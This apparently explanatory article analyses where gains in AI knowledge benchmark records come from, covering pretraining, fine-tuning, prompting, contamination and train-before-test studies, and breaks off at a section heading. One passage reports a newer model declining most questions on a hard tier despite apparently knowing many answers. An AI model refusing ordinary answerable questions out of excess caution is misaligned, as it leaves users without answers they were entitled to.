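# Where gains on AI knowledge benchmarks come from, and what that means for forecasting scores

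## What a benchmark record is and what can raise it

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions that tests what an AI model knows about academic or factual subjects. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and the record, or state of the art, is the highest score anyone has reported. Records are among the few public measures of how capable AI systems have become, so forecasting platforms ask people to predict them years ahead.

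A benchmark record rises when someone builds a better system, but the new score doesn't show what kind of work went into it. A laboratory may have spent a huge sum training a new model from scratch. Or another team may have taken an existing model, trained it slightly more or prompted it more effectively, and set the record at a tiny fraction of the cost.

### MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced the benchmark that goes by the initials MMLU. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered 15,908 questions by hand from free sources on the web, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing examination, and 14,080 of these make up the test itself. Every question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. An economics question in the style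 of MMLU, adapted from one of the paper's samples, runs like this:

> Governments discourage monopolies partly because
> (A) producers lose and consumers gain.
> (B) monopoly prices make production efficient but misdirect resources.
> (C) monopolists do little research.
> (D) monopolists charge more and sell less, so buyers lose out.

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) repeats two human scores from the MMLU paper, an average of 34.5% for online crowd workers and an estimated average of 89.8% for experts tested in their own fields.

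Humanity's Last Exam is the harder successor. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. About 24% are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the rest need a short exact answer. Around 14% include an image. One of the published samples concerns bird anatomy, and in simplified form it reads:

> Hummingbirds have a small oval bone on each side of the tail, embedded in the sheet of tendon where one of the tail muscles attaches. How many paired tendons does this bone support? Answer with a number.

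The organisers tried each submission on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions got that far. Scores therefore started near zero by design: OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7% and its o1 model 8.0%. (By August 2026 the top entry on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* stood at 55.5%.)

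Guessing raises scores much more on MMLU than on Humanity's Last Exam. A quarter of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam are multiple-choice, and a pure guesser could expect to get at most about a fifth of those right, for a total score of about 5%. On MMLU, if a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 43.9% then corresponds to knowing only about 25% of the material, and 86.4% corresponds to about 82%. Real models don't divide questions cleanly into known and unknown, but a raw MMLU score still overstates what a model knows, especially at the low end of the scale.

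Knowledge benchmarks also test reasoning, so a method that improves a model's reasoning can raise its score without adding any facts. *ReThinker* (2026) counts 976 mathematics questions among the 2,158 in Humanity's Last Exam that need no image, or 45%, and nobody answers those by recall alone. MMLU also mixes recall and reasoning, though to a lesser degree. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, it scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects were technical ones that rely on calculation.

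### Weights, prompts, attempts and information

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Some methods for raising a score change these numbers, and others don't.

Pretraining sets a model's weights. Developers feed the model a huge body of text, split into small pieces called tokens, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. The result is the base model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, as six times parameters times tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU on the assumption that models acquire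 their knowledge during pretraining. They reasoned that no model could learn the law from practice tests, because fewer than 5,000 US bar exam questions are available, but that a model could read whole legal encyclopedias.

Fine-tuning changes the weights again, using a much smaller set of chosen examples. *UnifiedQA* (2020) describes an early case of fine-tuning, which trained one pretrained model further on question answering in four formats. Post-training includes all changes made to the weights after pretraining. Besides fine-tuning, it includes reinforcement learning with checkable answers, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards it when the final answer is correct.

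Every other method leaves the weights unchanged and is called elicitation, which means getting more out of a model that already exists. The simplest tool is the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. A zero-shot prompt contains just the question. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the question to show the model what kind of answer the tester wants. Adding examples can raise scores a lot. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested their model Chinchilla on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. Chinchilla scored 16.6% with no examples, 31.5% with five and 35.5% with 64. So few examples can hardly have taught it the answers to thousands of unrelated questions, so most of the gain must come from the model making better use of what its weights already held.

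A prompt can also change how much the model writes before it answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples include their intermediate steps, and the model then produces steps of its own. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that just adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer elicits a decent amount of reasoning. In today's reasoning models, the effect of longer answers is harder to separate from the effect of training, because developers use reinforcement learning to make a long chain of thought the default. The gain then requires both the changed weights and the longer answers.

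Testers can also vary the number of attempts. They may accept one answer per question, as Artificial Analysis does for Humanity's Last Exam, or draw many answers and keep the most common one. They can also change what information is available. In a closed-book test the model has only its weights, while an open-book test also supplies documents, a search engine or other tools. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla's closed-book score of 35.5% on Natural Questions with an open-book record of 54.4%. The open-book figure came from a different system, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much looking things up helps, but it does show why a score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test produced it.

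### The record as a maximum

Put together, a system that sits a benchmark embodies three choices: a base model *b*, some further training *f* (possibly none), and an answering procedure *a*, which covers the prompt, the chain of thought, the attempts and the tools. Write S(*b*, *f*, *a*) for its score. The record at time *t* is then

R(*t*) = max S(*b*, *f*, *a*), taken over every eligible combination that anyone has reported by time *t*.

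A forecasting question needs a resolution rule that defines which systems and methods are eligible. The record on a given day can differ depending on the rule.

New reports cannot lower the record, because they only add combinations to the list from which the maximum is taken. A new model that scores below the record leaves it unchanged. The record can fall only through bookkeeping, such as a withdrawn result or a change to the questions. Humanity's Last Exam was revised in May 2025, and Artificial Analysis leaves out the image questions, so scores on its leaderboard and scores on the original set come from different tests.

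It also follows that one change is enough to raise a record, and the early history of MMLU has a fairly clear example of each kind. Changing the answering procedure raised GPT-3's score. Hendrycks and colleagues measured about 37.7% when the prompt contained only the question and 43.9% when it also included five solved examples, a gain of 6.2 points with the same weights.

Further training can raise a model's score. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 69.3% with five examples, according to *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022). Google then fine-tuned it on 1,836 tasks, some with written-out chains of thought, to make Flan-PaLM, according to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of such systems. Fine-tuning raised the score by 5.9 points to 75.2%, also with five examples. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists Flan-PaLM's score as the best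 earlier result.

For the base model, the best comparison is between two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which used the same training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the same test procedure, MMLU accuracy rose from 60.0% for Gopher to 67.6% for Chinchilla (the Chinchilla paper's abstract and the MMLU leaderboard give 67.5%), so a base model can improve without more training compute.

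The three gains were about 6, 6 and 7.5 points, too close in size for anyone to tell which kind of change produced each one.

Taking a maximum also favours whoever tested under the most favourable conditions. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models reran MMLU on many models under one uniform procedure and compared the results with the scores that developers had published. Most scores differed by less than two points, but Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 60.1% to 56.6% and GPT-4 from 86.4% to 82.4%. OpenAI obtained its GPT-4 score from the base model, while Stanford tested a later version offered to customers, so some of the four-point drop may be due to the model rather than the procedure. Even so, a rise of two or three points in a record may be due entirely to the test conditions.

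### The MMLU record from 2020 to 2023

The table shows the MMLU record from the benchmark's publication to GPT-4. Scores are percentages, and the gain is the increase over the previous record.

| System | Reported | Score | Gain | The change behind it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, few-shot | Sept 2020 | 43.9 | – | Base model with five solved examples in the prompt | Hendrycks and colleagues |
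| UnifiedQA | by Jan 2021 | 48.9 | 5.0 | Fine-tuning on question answering, with a much smaller base model | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | no date | 53.9 | 5.0 | Fine-tuning of the same GPT-3 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | 60.0 | 6.1 | New pretraining, larger model | Rae and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | 67.5 | 7.5 | New pretraining, smaller model, more text | Hoffmann and colleagues |
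| PaLM | by Oct 2022 | 69.3 | 1.8 | New pretraining, larger model | *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* |
| U-PaLM | Oct 2022 | 70.7 | 1.4 | PaLM with about 0.1% more training compute | *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* |
| Flan-PaLM | late 2022 | 75.2 | 4.5 | Fine-tuning of PaLM on 1,836 tasks | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 86.4 | 11.2 | New pretraining, no fine-tuning | OpenAI |

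Two of the early dates are uncertain. Rae and colleagues credit the UnifiedQA score to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which appeared on 7 September 2020 and reached its last version on 12 January 2021. The leaderboard that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain lists the fine-tuned GPT-3 result without a reporting date, so its place in the sequence is based on its score.

The oddest entry is UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned version of T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3. In the tests in the MMLU paper, T5 scored 24.8% without the fine-tuning, no better than chance. After fine-tuning on other question sets, it scored 48.9% and beat GPT-3, which was given five examples. T5 probably had much of the knowledge already but no practice at giving multiple-choice answers, since a modest collection of quiz questions is unlikely to have taught it that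 much law and medicine.

The cause of a gain is harder to identify than it looks from the table's "change" column, because it depends on which systems are compared. The fine-tuned GPT-3 had a far larger base model than UnifiedQA, the system it displaced. But it had the same base model as few-shot GPT-3, and fine-tuning added ten points. Anyone labeling the step "pretraining" or "fine-tuning" has to choose one of these comparisons.

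The gain column also understates what new base models contributed. Gopher beat GPT-3 by 16.1 points when both were given five examples, but it raised the record by only 6.1 because fine-tuning had already raised GPT-3's score by ten points. Gopher itself was not fine-tuned. Similarly, GPT-4 scored 17.1 points above PaLM with the same kind of prompt, but only 11.2 above the previous record. GPT-4's gain is the largest in the table, but OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training compute, so outsiders can't explain the gain more specifically than "new pretraining".

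The table can't show how much the answering procedure affects scores. Putting five examples in the prompt had become the standard way to report MMLU, so the procedure barely varied and almost all the changes were in the other two factors. Among later systems, which think at length and search the web, the procedure varies as much as anything else.

MMLU has since saturated. By January 2025 the leading models scored above 90%, past the estimate for human experts, and there was little left to forecast. But newer tests pose the same difficulty for forecasters. Someone looking at Flan-PaLM's 75.2% at the end of 2022 could know that the latest gain came from fine-tuning an existing model. They might have concluded that the easy improvement was used up and expected a lull. They might instead have expected a leap, reasoning that a stronger base model was still to come and could be fine-tuned too.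 Or they could have ignored the cause and extended the trend line. Scores did leap, but one case isn't enough to show which way of reasoning is reliable. Does it matter to a forecaster whether the last gain came from the base model, further training or the answering procedure?

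## What larger pretraining adds on knowledge questions

Most of the facts stored in a model's weights come from pretraining, so it is a natural place to start when judging whether the source of a gain matters. A larger pretraining run can raise a knowledge score in several ways, and their importance varies by benchmark.

### How predicting text stores facts

Suppose the training text includes a sentence about the Scottish band Love and Money, which three musicians formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. When the model reaches the word "bassist", it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Early in training, it gives "Bobby" a probability near zero, so the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make "Bobby" more likely. A single adjustment has a small effect, and later adjustments for other text partly undo it. If the same fact comes up many times, the effects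 add up until the model can supply the name itself.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites experiments that put the limit on what a network can store at about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. If a university is known only to have been founded within a span of about 500 years, storing the exact year takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits. Better engineering can't reduce this number much, because the year can't be worked out from anything else the model has learned. But a better training method can fit more skill into the same number of parameters, because a model that has learned how to add, for example, doesn't need to store every sum.

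Facts also get in each other's way. A network has far more facts to store than it has independent directions to store them in, so it keeps them as overlapping patterns, and reading one out picks up interference from the others. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, turn this into a condition for recall. Let *f* be how often a fact occurs in the training text, and *n* the effective number of dimensions available for storing facts, which grows with the number of parameters. The model recalls the fact when

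*f*^β > *c*/√*n*

where *c* is a constant and β describes how quickly repetition strengthens the trace. The left side is the strength of the stored fact and the right side is the typical interference. With β = 1, a model with four times the capacity can recall facts that occur half as often. A rare fact therefore needs more repetitions or a bigger model.

The same reasoning explains why returns diminish, since a few facts appear constantly and most hardly ever appear. Smith and colleagues estimate from a catalogue of scholarly concepts that the *k*-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−1.23). With β = 1 again, ten times the capacity would let a model recall only about two and a half times as many facts.

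Smith and colleagues tested the idea by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from fewer than 50 publications to millions, and checking the answers automatically. Among 16 models from four families, model size and the amount of literature on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and 74–94% within a single family. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the families, while a tenfold larger literature added about 0.08. They acknowledge that other theories could produce the same curve. The size of a topic's literature is also only a rough stand-in for how often a particular fact occurs.

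For a model to learn a particular fact, its training data has to repeat that fact, not just mention the subject often. Almost every text about a famous bridge gives its name, for example, but few mention when it opened. Li compared how accurately models answered questions about the names and founding years of places and institutions. For those with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models got 73% of names right but only 47% of years. For the most obscure group, the figures were 30% and 26%.

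### Gopher and Chinchilla

With *N* for parameters and *D* for tokens, the rule of thumb for training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. For DeepMind's two models the formula gives:

- Gopher: 6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations
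- Chinchilla: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

The formula is approximate, and DeepMind planned the Gopher and Chinchilla runs to use the same compute budget. Chinchilla still scored more than seven points higher on MMLU. A forecaster using only parameter counts would have expected it to score lower, and one using only training compute would have expected a tie.

DeepMind based Chinchilla's size on an experiment in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 smaller models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They found that developers with a growing budget should double the amount of training text whenever they double the model's size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about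 one for Gopher.

Chinchilla recalled more facts than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, probably because Gopher was trained on too little text to get near the limit set by its size. Chinchilla was trained on 4.7 times as much text, so if the extra text resembled the rest, each fact came up about 4.7 times as often. Cutting the parameters to a quarter would roughly double the interference, if effective capacity is proportional to size. On those assumptions, more facts meet the recall condition, but nobody has checked the assumptions for these two models, and some of the gain on MMLU may have come from better reasoning.

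A pretraining gain can come from a larger model, more text or a better balance between the two. Developers could correct the balance only once, and further gains of this kind then needed a bigger training budget. Many developers now deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because this lets them use a smaller model, which is cheaper to run.

### Facts that models store but can't recall

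A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it but can't produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates the two cases. It calls a fact "encoded" if it is stored in the model's weights and "recalled" if the model can produce it when asked. More pretraining is the obvious remedy for a fact the model never encoded. Better post-training or more thinking might be enough when the model has encoded the fact but can't recall it.

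The researchers sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out facts, wrote questions about them and used web searches to remove questions with more than one good answer. After a manual check, 2,150 facts remained, with ten questions each.

The encoding test imitates pretraining. The model sees the start of the Wikipedia passage, typically about 100 words, up to just before the fact, and has to continue it. For Love and Money, the passage stops where Paterson's name should come. Because chatbots usually answer questions rather than continue articles, another version shows the same passage and then asks for the bassist's name.

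The recall test has eight questions and does not include the passage. Two questions, worded differently, ask which bassist helped to form Love and Money. Two more ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed with three former members of the group Friends Again. The other four are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times. A question's grade *g* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect answers, leaving out any that the grader couldn't classify. The definitions are then:

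- A model *encodes* a fact if *g* > 0.5 on **at least one** of the two passage tasks.
- A model *knows* a fact if *g* > 0.5 on **all four** open questions.

The standard for knowing a fact is deliberately higher, because someone who really knows a fact can recall it in either direction. Calderon and colleagues asked the open questions with and without thinking, but allowed no thinking in the encoding test so that a model couldn't work out a fact it hadn't stored.

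The researchers tested 13 models, from Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, and sorted each model's facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for three of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 23.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 31.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
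| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 8.6 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 36.2 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% (the paper's introduction gives the range as 25–33%). Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Thinking therefore seems mainly to help a model recall facts it has already encoded.

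Recall fails most often on obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, close to the 99.5% for the most-visited fifth. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% of those from the most-visited.

Models also did worse on the reversed questions when they had to answer without options. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With four options, most models did at least as well on the reversed questions as on the originals. MMLU is entirely multiple-choice, so it probably hides some recall failures that would lower a model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, where most answers are written out.

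### Why scale still matters for rare facts

Calderon and colleagues infer that future progress may depend less on scale than on getting models to use what they have already encoded. Models do have little left to encode of the facts in their test. But the researchers looked for facts that even small models were likely to have encoded, and they took them from Wikipedia, which developers are keen to include in training text. They warn that the results may not carry over to other sources.

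Their figures also show that recall improves with model size. Dividing direct recall by encoding gives the share of stored facts that a model can produce without thinking. In the Gemma 3 family, that share rises from 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues stress that recall failures made up a growing share of the errors as models grew, but that happened because encoding failures fell so quickly, not because recall got worse.

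The evidence on harder facts is less favourable to their conclusion. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and later set aside 89 that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The hardest include questions about rarely cited computer scientists. Li tested 93 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size alone explained 91% of the variation in accuracy, and each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. In a similar analysis of 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did hardly better than older ones of the same size. The difference was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

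Li then did the same for four widely used benchmarks, using developers' published scores. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions that require a lot of reasoning. The last column converts Li's monthly figures to yearly ones.

| Benchmark | Models | Variation explained by size | Yearly gain at fixed size (points) |
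|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 7.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 9.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 23.9 |

At a given size, newer models are far better than older ones at science reasoning but barely better at recalling facts. Gains on MMLU fall in between, which fits its mix of recall and reasoning. A small new model can match a large old one on MMLU while knowing fewer obscure facts.

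Some of the link between model size and score in Li's test comes from how Li built it. Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them, and dropped the roughly 15% that a smaller model answered and a larger one failed. This favours questions that large models get right. Developers' SimpleQA scores involve no such filter and also rise with model size, but they cover only ten models.

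Developers have tended to train newer models on more text, so it is a little surprising that these models didn't do better on knowledge questions than older models of the same size. This may be because small models in 2023 were already trained on so much text that they had little room left for rare facts. Gopher, trained on about one token per parameter, would have had much more room.

A model's willingness to answer affects its score too. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's test, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. On one of the harder tiers, the newer model declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older one. Li suspects that the newer model knew many of the answers and was just more cautious. If a benchmark counts only correct answers, this caution can hide a gain from pretraining.

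Leading models also have plenty of room to improve on specialist facts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 54% of them correctly, although it had encoded 98% of Wikipedia facts. The two figures measure different things, since some of the wrong answers may be failures to recall facts the model had encoded, but near-perfect encoding of Wikipedia doesn't guarantee a near-perfect score on other questions.

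For the rarest facts, moderate increases in model size may not be enough. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 obscure facts in Arabic and English. Each model failed to show knowledge of 67–93% of the facts in each language, and larger models from the same family still missed most of them. A higher thinking setting made models spend longer on a wrong answer without correcting it. Since thinking mostly recovers facts that a model has encoded, the most likely explanation is that most of the missed facts were never in the weights. The models also tended to miss the same facts, which suggests that the training text is the common cause, because no developer's model can learn a fact that the web hardly ever states.

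Calderon and colleagues are probably right that better recall would now help more than better storage for common facts. Larger models still have a clear advantage on rarer facts, at least when the training text mentions them often enough.

### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

In early 2025 OpenAI was improving its models in two ways at once, which provides a rough natural experiment. One way was to scale up pretraining. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presents GPT-4.5 as an example of this approach and as the company's largest model yet. The other approach produced the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, which, unlike GPT-4.5, thought before answering.

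OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4.5's size. Fortune (2025) reports that outside experts estimate it has as many as 4 or 5 trillion parameters, and GPT-4 up to 1.8 trillion. The table compares GPT-4.5 with the reasoning models and with GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model. All scores are percentages from OpenAI. The SimpleQA scores come from a chart in its announcement, and Weights & Biases identifies which model each one belongs to.

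| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 38.2 | 62.5 | 47 | 15 |
| GPQA | Science reasoning | 53.6 | 71.4 | – | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 36.7 | – | 87.3 |
| MMMLU | MMLU in many languages | 81.5 | 85.1 | – | 81.1 |

GPT-4.5 beat o3-mini by 47.5 points on factual recall, but trailed it by 8.3 points on science reasoning and 50.6 points on mathematics. A forecaster who treated these tests as measures of general ability would have struggled to say which model was better.

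The comparison with o3-mini exaggerates the contrast, because o3-mini was probably much smaller and was also trained to think. The SimpleQA score for o1 is more informative. Many outsiders believe o1 started from a base model much like GPT-4o's. If so, reasoning training and thinking together added about 9 points on SimpleQA, while the larger pretraining run behind GPT-4.5 added about 24. The 24-point figure is rough, because OpenAI also improved GPT-4.5's post-training.

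GPT-4.5 also outscored GPT-4o by 17.8 points in science and 27.4 points in mathematics, without any thinking. Larger pretraining therefore helps with reasoning as well as recall, even if training a model to think helps more. The smallest improvement was 3.6 points, on the multilingual version of MMLU, where GPT-4o already scored above 80%.

The improvement came with much higher prices. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Those prices were 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's, respectively. OpenAI soon scheduled the model for removal when it released cheaper ones, according to *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*.

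### How a new base model moves a record

Developers can fine-tune a stronger base model, train it to think and give it tools, so a pretraining gain can carry over to every system they build on that model. Such a gain also tends to show up on many benchmarks at once, as it did for GPT-4.5. A forecaster who sees a new base model do well on several unrelated tests has reason to expect higher scores on others.

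But each further gain of the same size takes a larger increase in parameters and compute. In Li's test, another 16 points takes ten times as many parameters. A developer who kept to 20 tokens per parameter would also need ten times as much text, so training compute would rise a hundredfold. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token, and training compute depends mainly on those active parameters. Li found that factual accuracy followed the total number of parameters more closely than the active number, so a developer can add room for facts without raising training compute in proportion.

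The gains are also uneven over time, because developers release larger base models infrequently. On Li's test with thinking turned off, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 75.8%, versions 5.1 to 5.4 scored between 68% and 72%, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Li thinks the last jump came from a larger model, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the models' sizes, and part of the pattern may be due to changes in how often the models decline to answer. Based on the mistakes the models shared, Li thinks OpenAI probably retrained the versions in between as well. If so, a new pretraining run doesn't necessarily add factual knowledge unless the model also gets bigger.

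A better base model doesn't always raise the record when it comes out. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o by almost 18 points on GPQA but didn't set a record, because o3-mini already scored higher. OpenAI expected models like GPT-4.5 to become a stronger foundation for later reasoning models. On a test that rewards reasoning, larger pretraining may therefore raise the record only months later, as part of a gain that seems to come from better post-training.

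## What fine-tuning on the task adds

Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so it is a poor way to teach a model thousands of new facts. It can still raise a knowledge score a great deal. For example, fine-tuning raised T5's MMLU score from chance level to above GPT-3's.

A small change to the guessing formula for MMLU shows how this can happen. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers but turns that knowledge into the right letter only a share *u* of the time, and guesses otherwise. Its expected score on four-option questions is

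*uk* + (1 − *uk*)/4

The share *u* represents task familiarity, which is how used a model is to the format and kind of question, apart from what it knows. If *k* is 60%, the model scores 25% when *u* is zero, 47.5% when *u* is one half and 70% when *u* is 1. When *u* is near zero, even a very well-informed model scores about as low as one that knows nothing.

### Leaked questions, practice questions and instructions

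Three kinds of training can raise a model's score on MMLU's law questions. The first is contamination, in which the training data contains those exact questions with their answers, so the model can answer from memory. The second is training on the test task, which here means training on thousands of four-option questions from other sources. The third is instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many sorts of request with good responses, such as translations, summaries and answers to questions. Contamination makes a score misleading even when it is unintentional, while the other two are ordinary ways to make a model more useful.

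The effect of contamination varies more than one might expect. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published all the training data along with the weights. The team searched the data used in a late stage of training for short runs of words that also occur in benchmarks, and removed documents that shared enough text with a test. They found complete validation or test sets inside popular public datasets. They then trained the same model twice on 100 billion tokens, once with the leaked material and once without.

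The leaks raised scores substantially on some benchmarks, including the reading comprehension tests DROP and SQuAD, but made no difference on others. All of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, had leaked into the data, yet the model did better on it after the team removed the leak. The likely reason is that the leaked copies had a different format from the test. Memorisation may not explain all of the rise on DROP, because the clean-up also removed over 60,000 of DROP's training questions, which were legitimate practice for the test.

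Flan-PaLM, the classic example of instruction tuning, scored 5.9 points higher on MMLU than PaLM. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that Flan-PaLM improved on PaLM by an average of 9.4% across a range of tests, so its gain on MMLU seems to have been smaller than on most of them.

This kind of instruction tuning also gives models a lot of practice for tests. Ettinger and colleagues found that Flan, the public collection of such data, consists of benchmark questions put into templates, so nobody can say how much of the 5.9 points came from following instructions better and how much from practice on exam-style questions. Fine-tuning had added 24 points to T5 and 10 to GPT-3. The shrinking gains are consistent with stronger models needing less practice, although the three teams used different data.

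### Newer and older models at equal compute

By 2024, new models seemed to perform far better than old ones trained with the same amount of compute. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) investigated whether the new models were better or had just been trained more on the kinds of tasks being tested. They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K.

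They split the models at November 2023. From about that time, developers' reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining, or pretraining text chosen for its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers estimated each model's training compute by the usual rule of thumb and fitted this equation:

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

- *A* is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
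- *C* is its training compute.
- *c* is the value of log *C* at which models start to do better than guessing. Below it, the first term is zero.
- *α* is the slope, or how much accuracy rises with each unit of log *C* above that point.
- *N* is 1 for a model from after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- *θ* is the average advantage of the newer models at equal compute.
- *r* is the score from pure guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and about zero on GSM8K.

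For an old and a new model with the same compute, the right-hand side differs only in *θN*, so the expected difference between their scores is *θ*. The estimate of *θ* was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The equation explained over 90% of the variation in scores on both benchmarks.

The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions and tested them all again, a procedure now known as train-before-test. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. They went through the set three times with each model. This is very little training compared with pretraining. Meta's Llama 2 models were pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, and three passes through the multiple-choice set add about 90 million, or less than 0.005% of that.

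After fine-tuning, the newer models' advantage almost disappeared. They scored half a point below the older models on MMLU, and the gap on GSM8K was also about half a point. Neither difference was statistically significant. Many older models had started at chance level and gained ten points or more, while the newer ones gained little, presumably because they had already been trained on similar tasks.

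The extra training also changed comparisons between developers. Before it, Pythia models of every size scored at chance on MMLU, and the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2. Afterwards, scores depended on compute, and all three families followed nearly the same line. Pythia's developers had trained their models on text with little exam-style material, so these models fit the case where *u* is near zero.

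The result held when the researchers moved the dividing date to September 2023 and to January 2024. It also held when they gave the newer models an unfair advantage by choosing the best fine-tuning settings for those models alone, which turned a half-point MMLU lead for the older models into a half-point lead for the newer ones. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, fine-tuning shrank a 6.3-point gap on MMLU to about 0.1 points.

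### Recreating the gap

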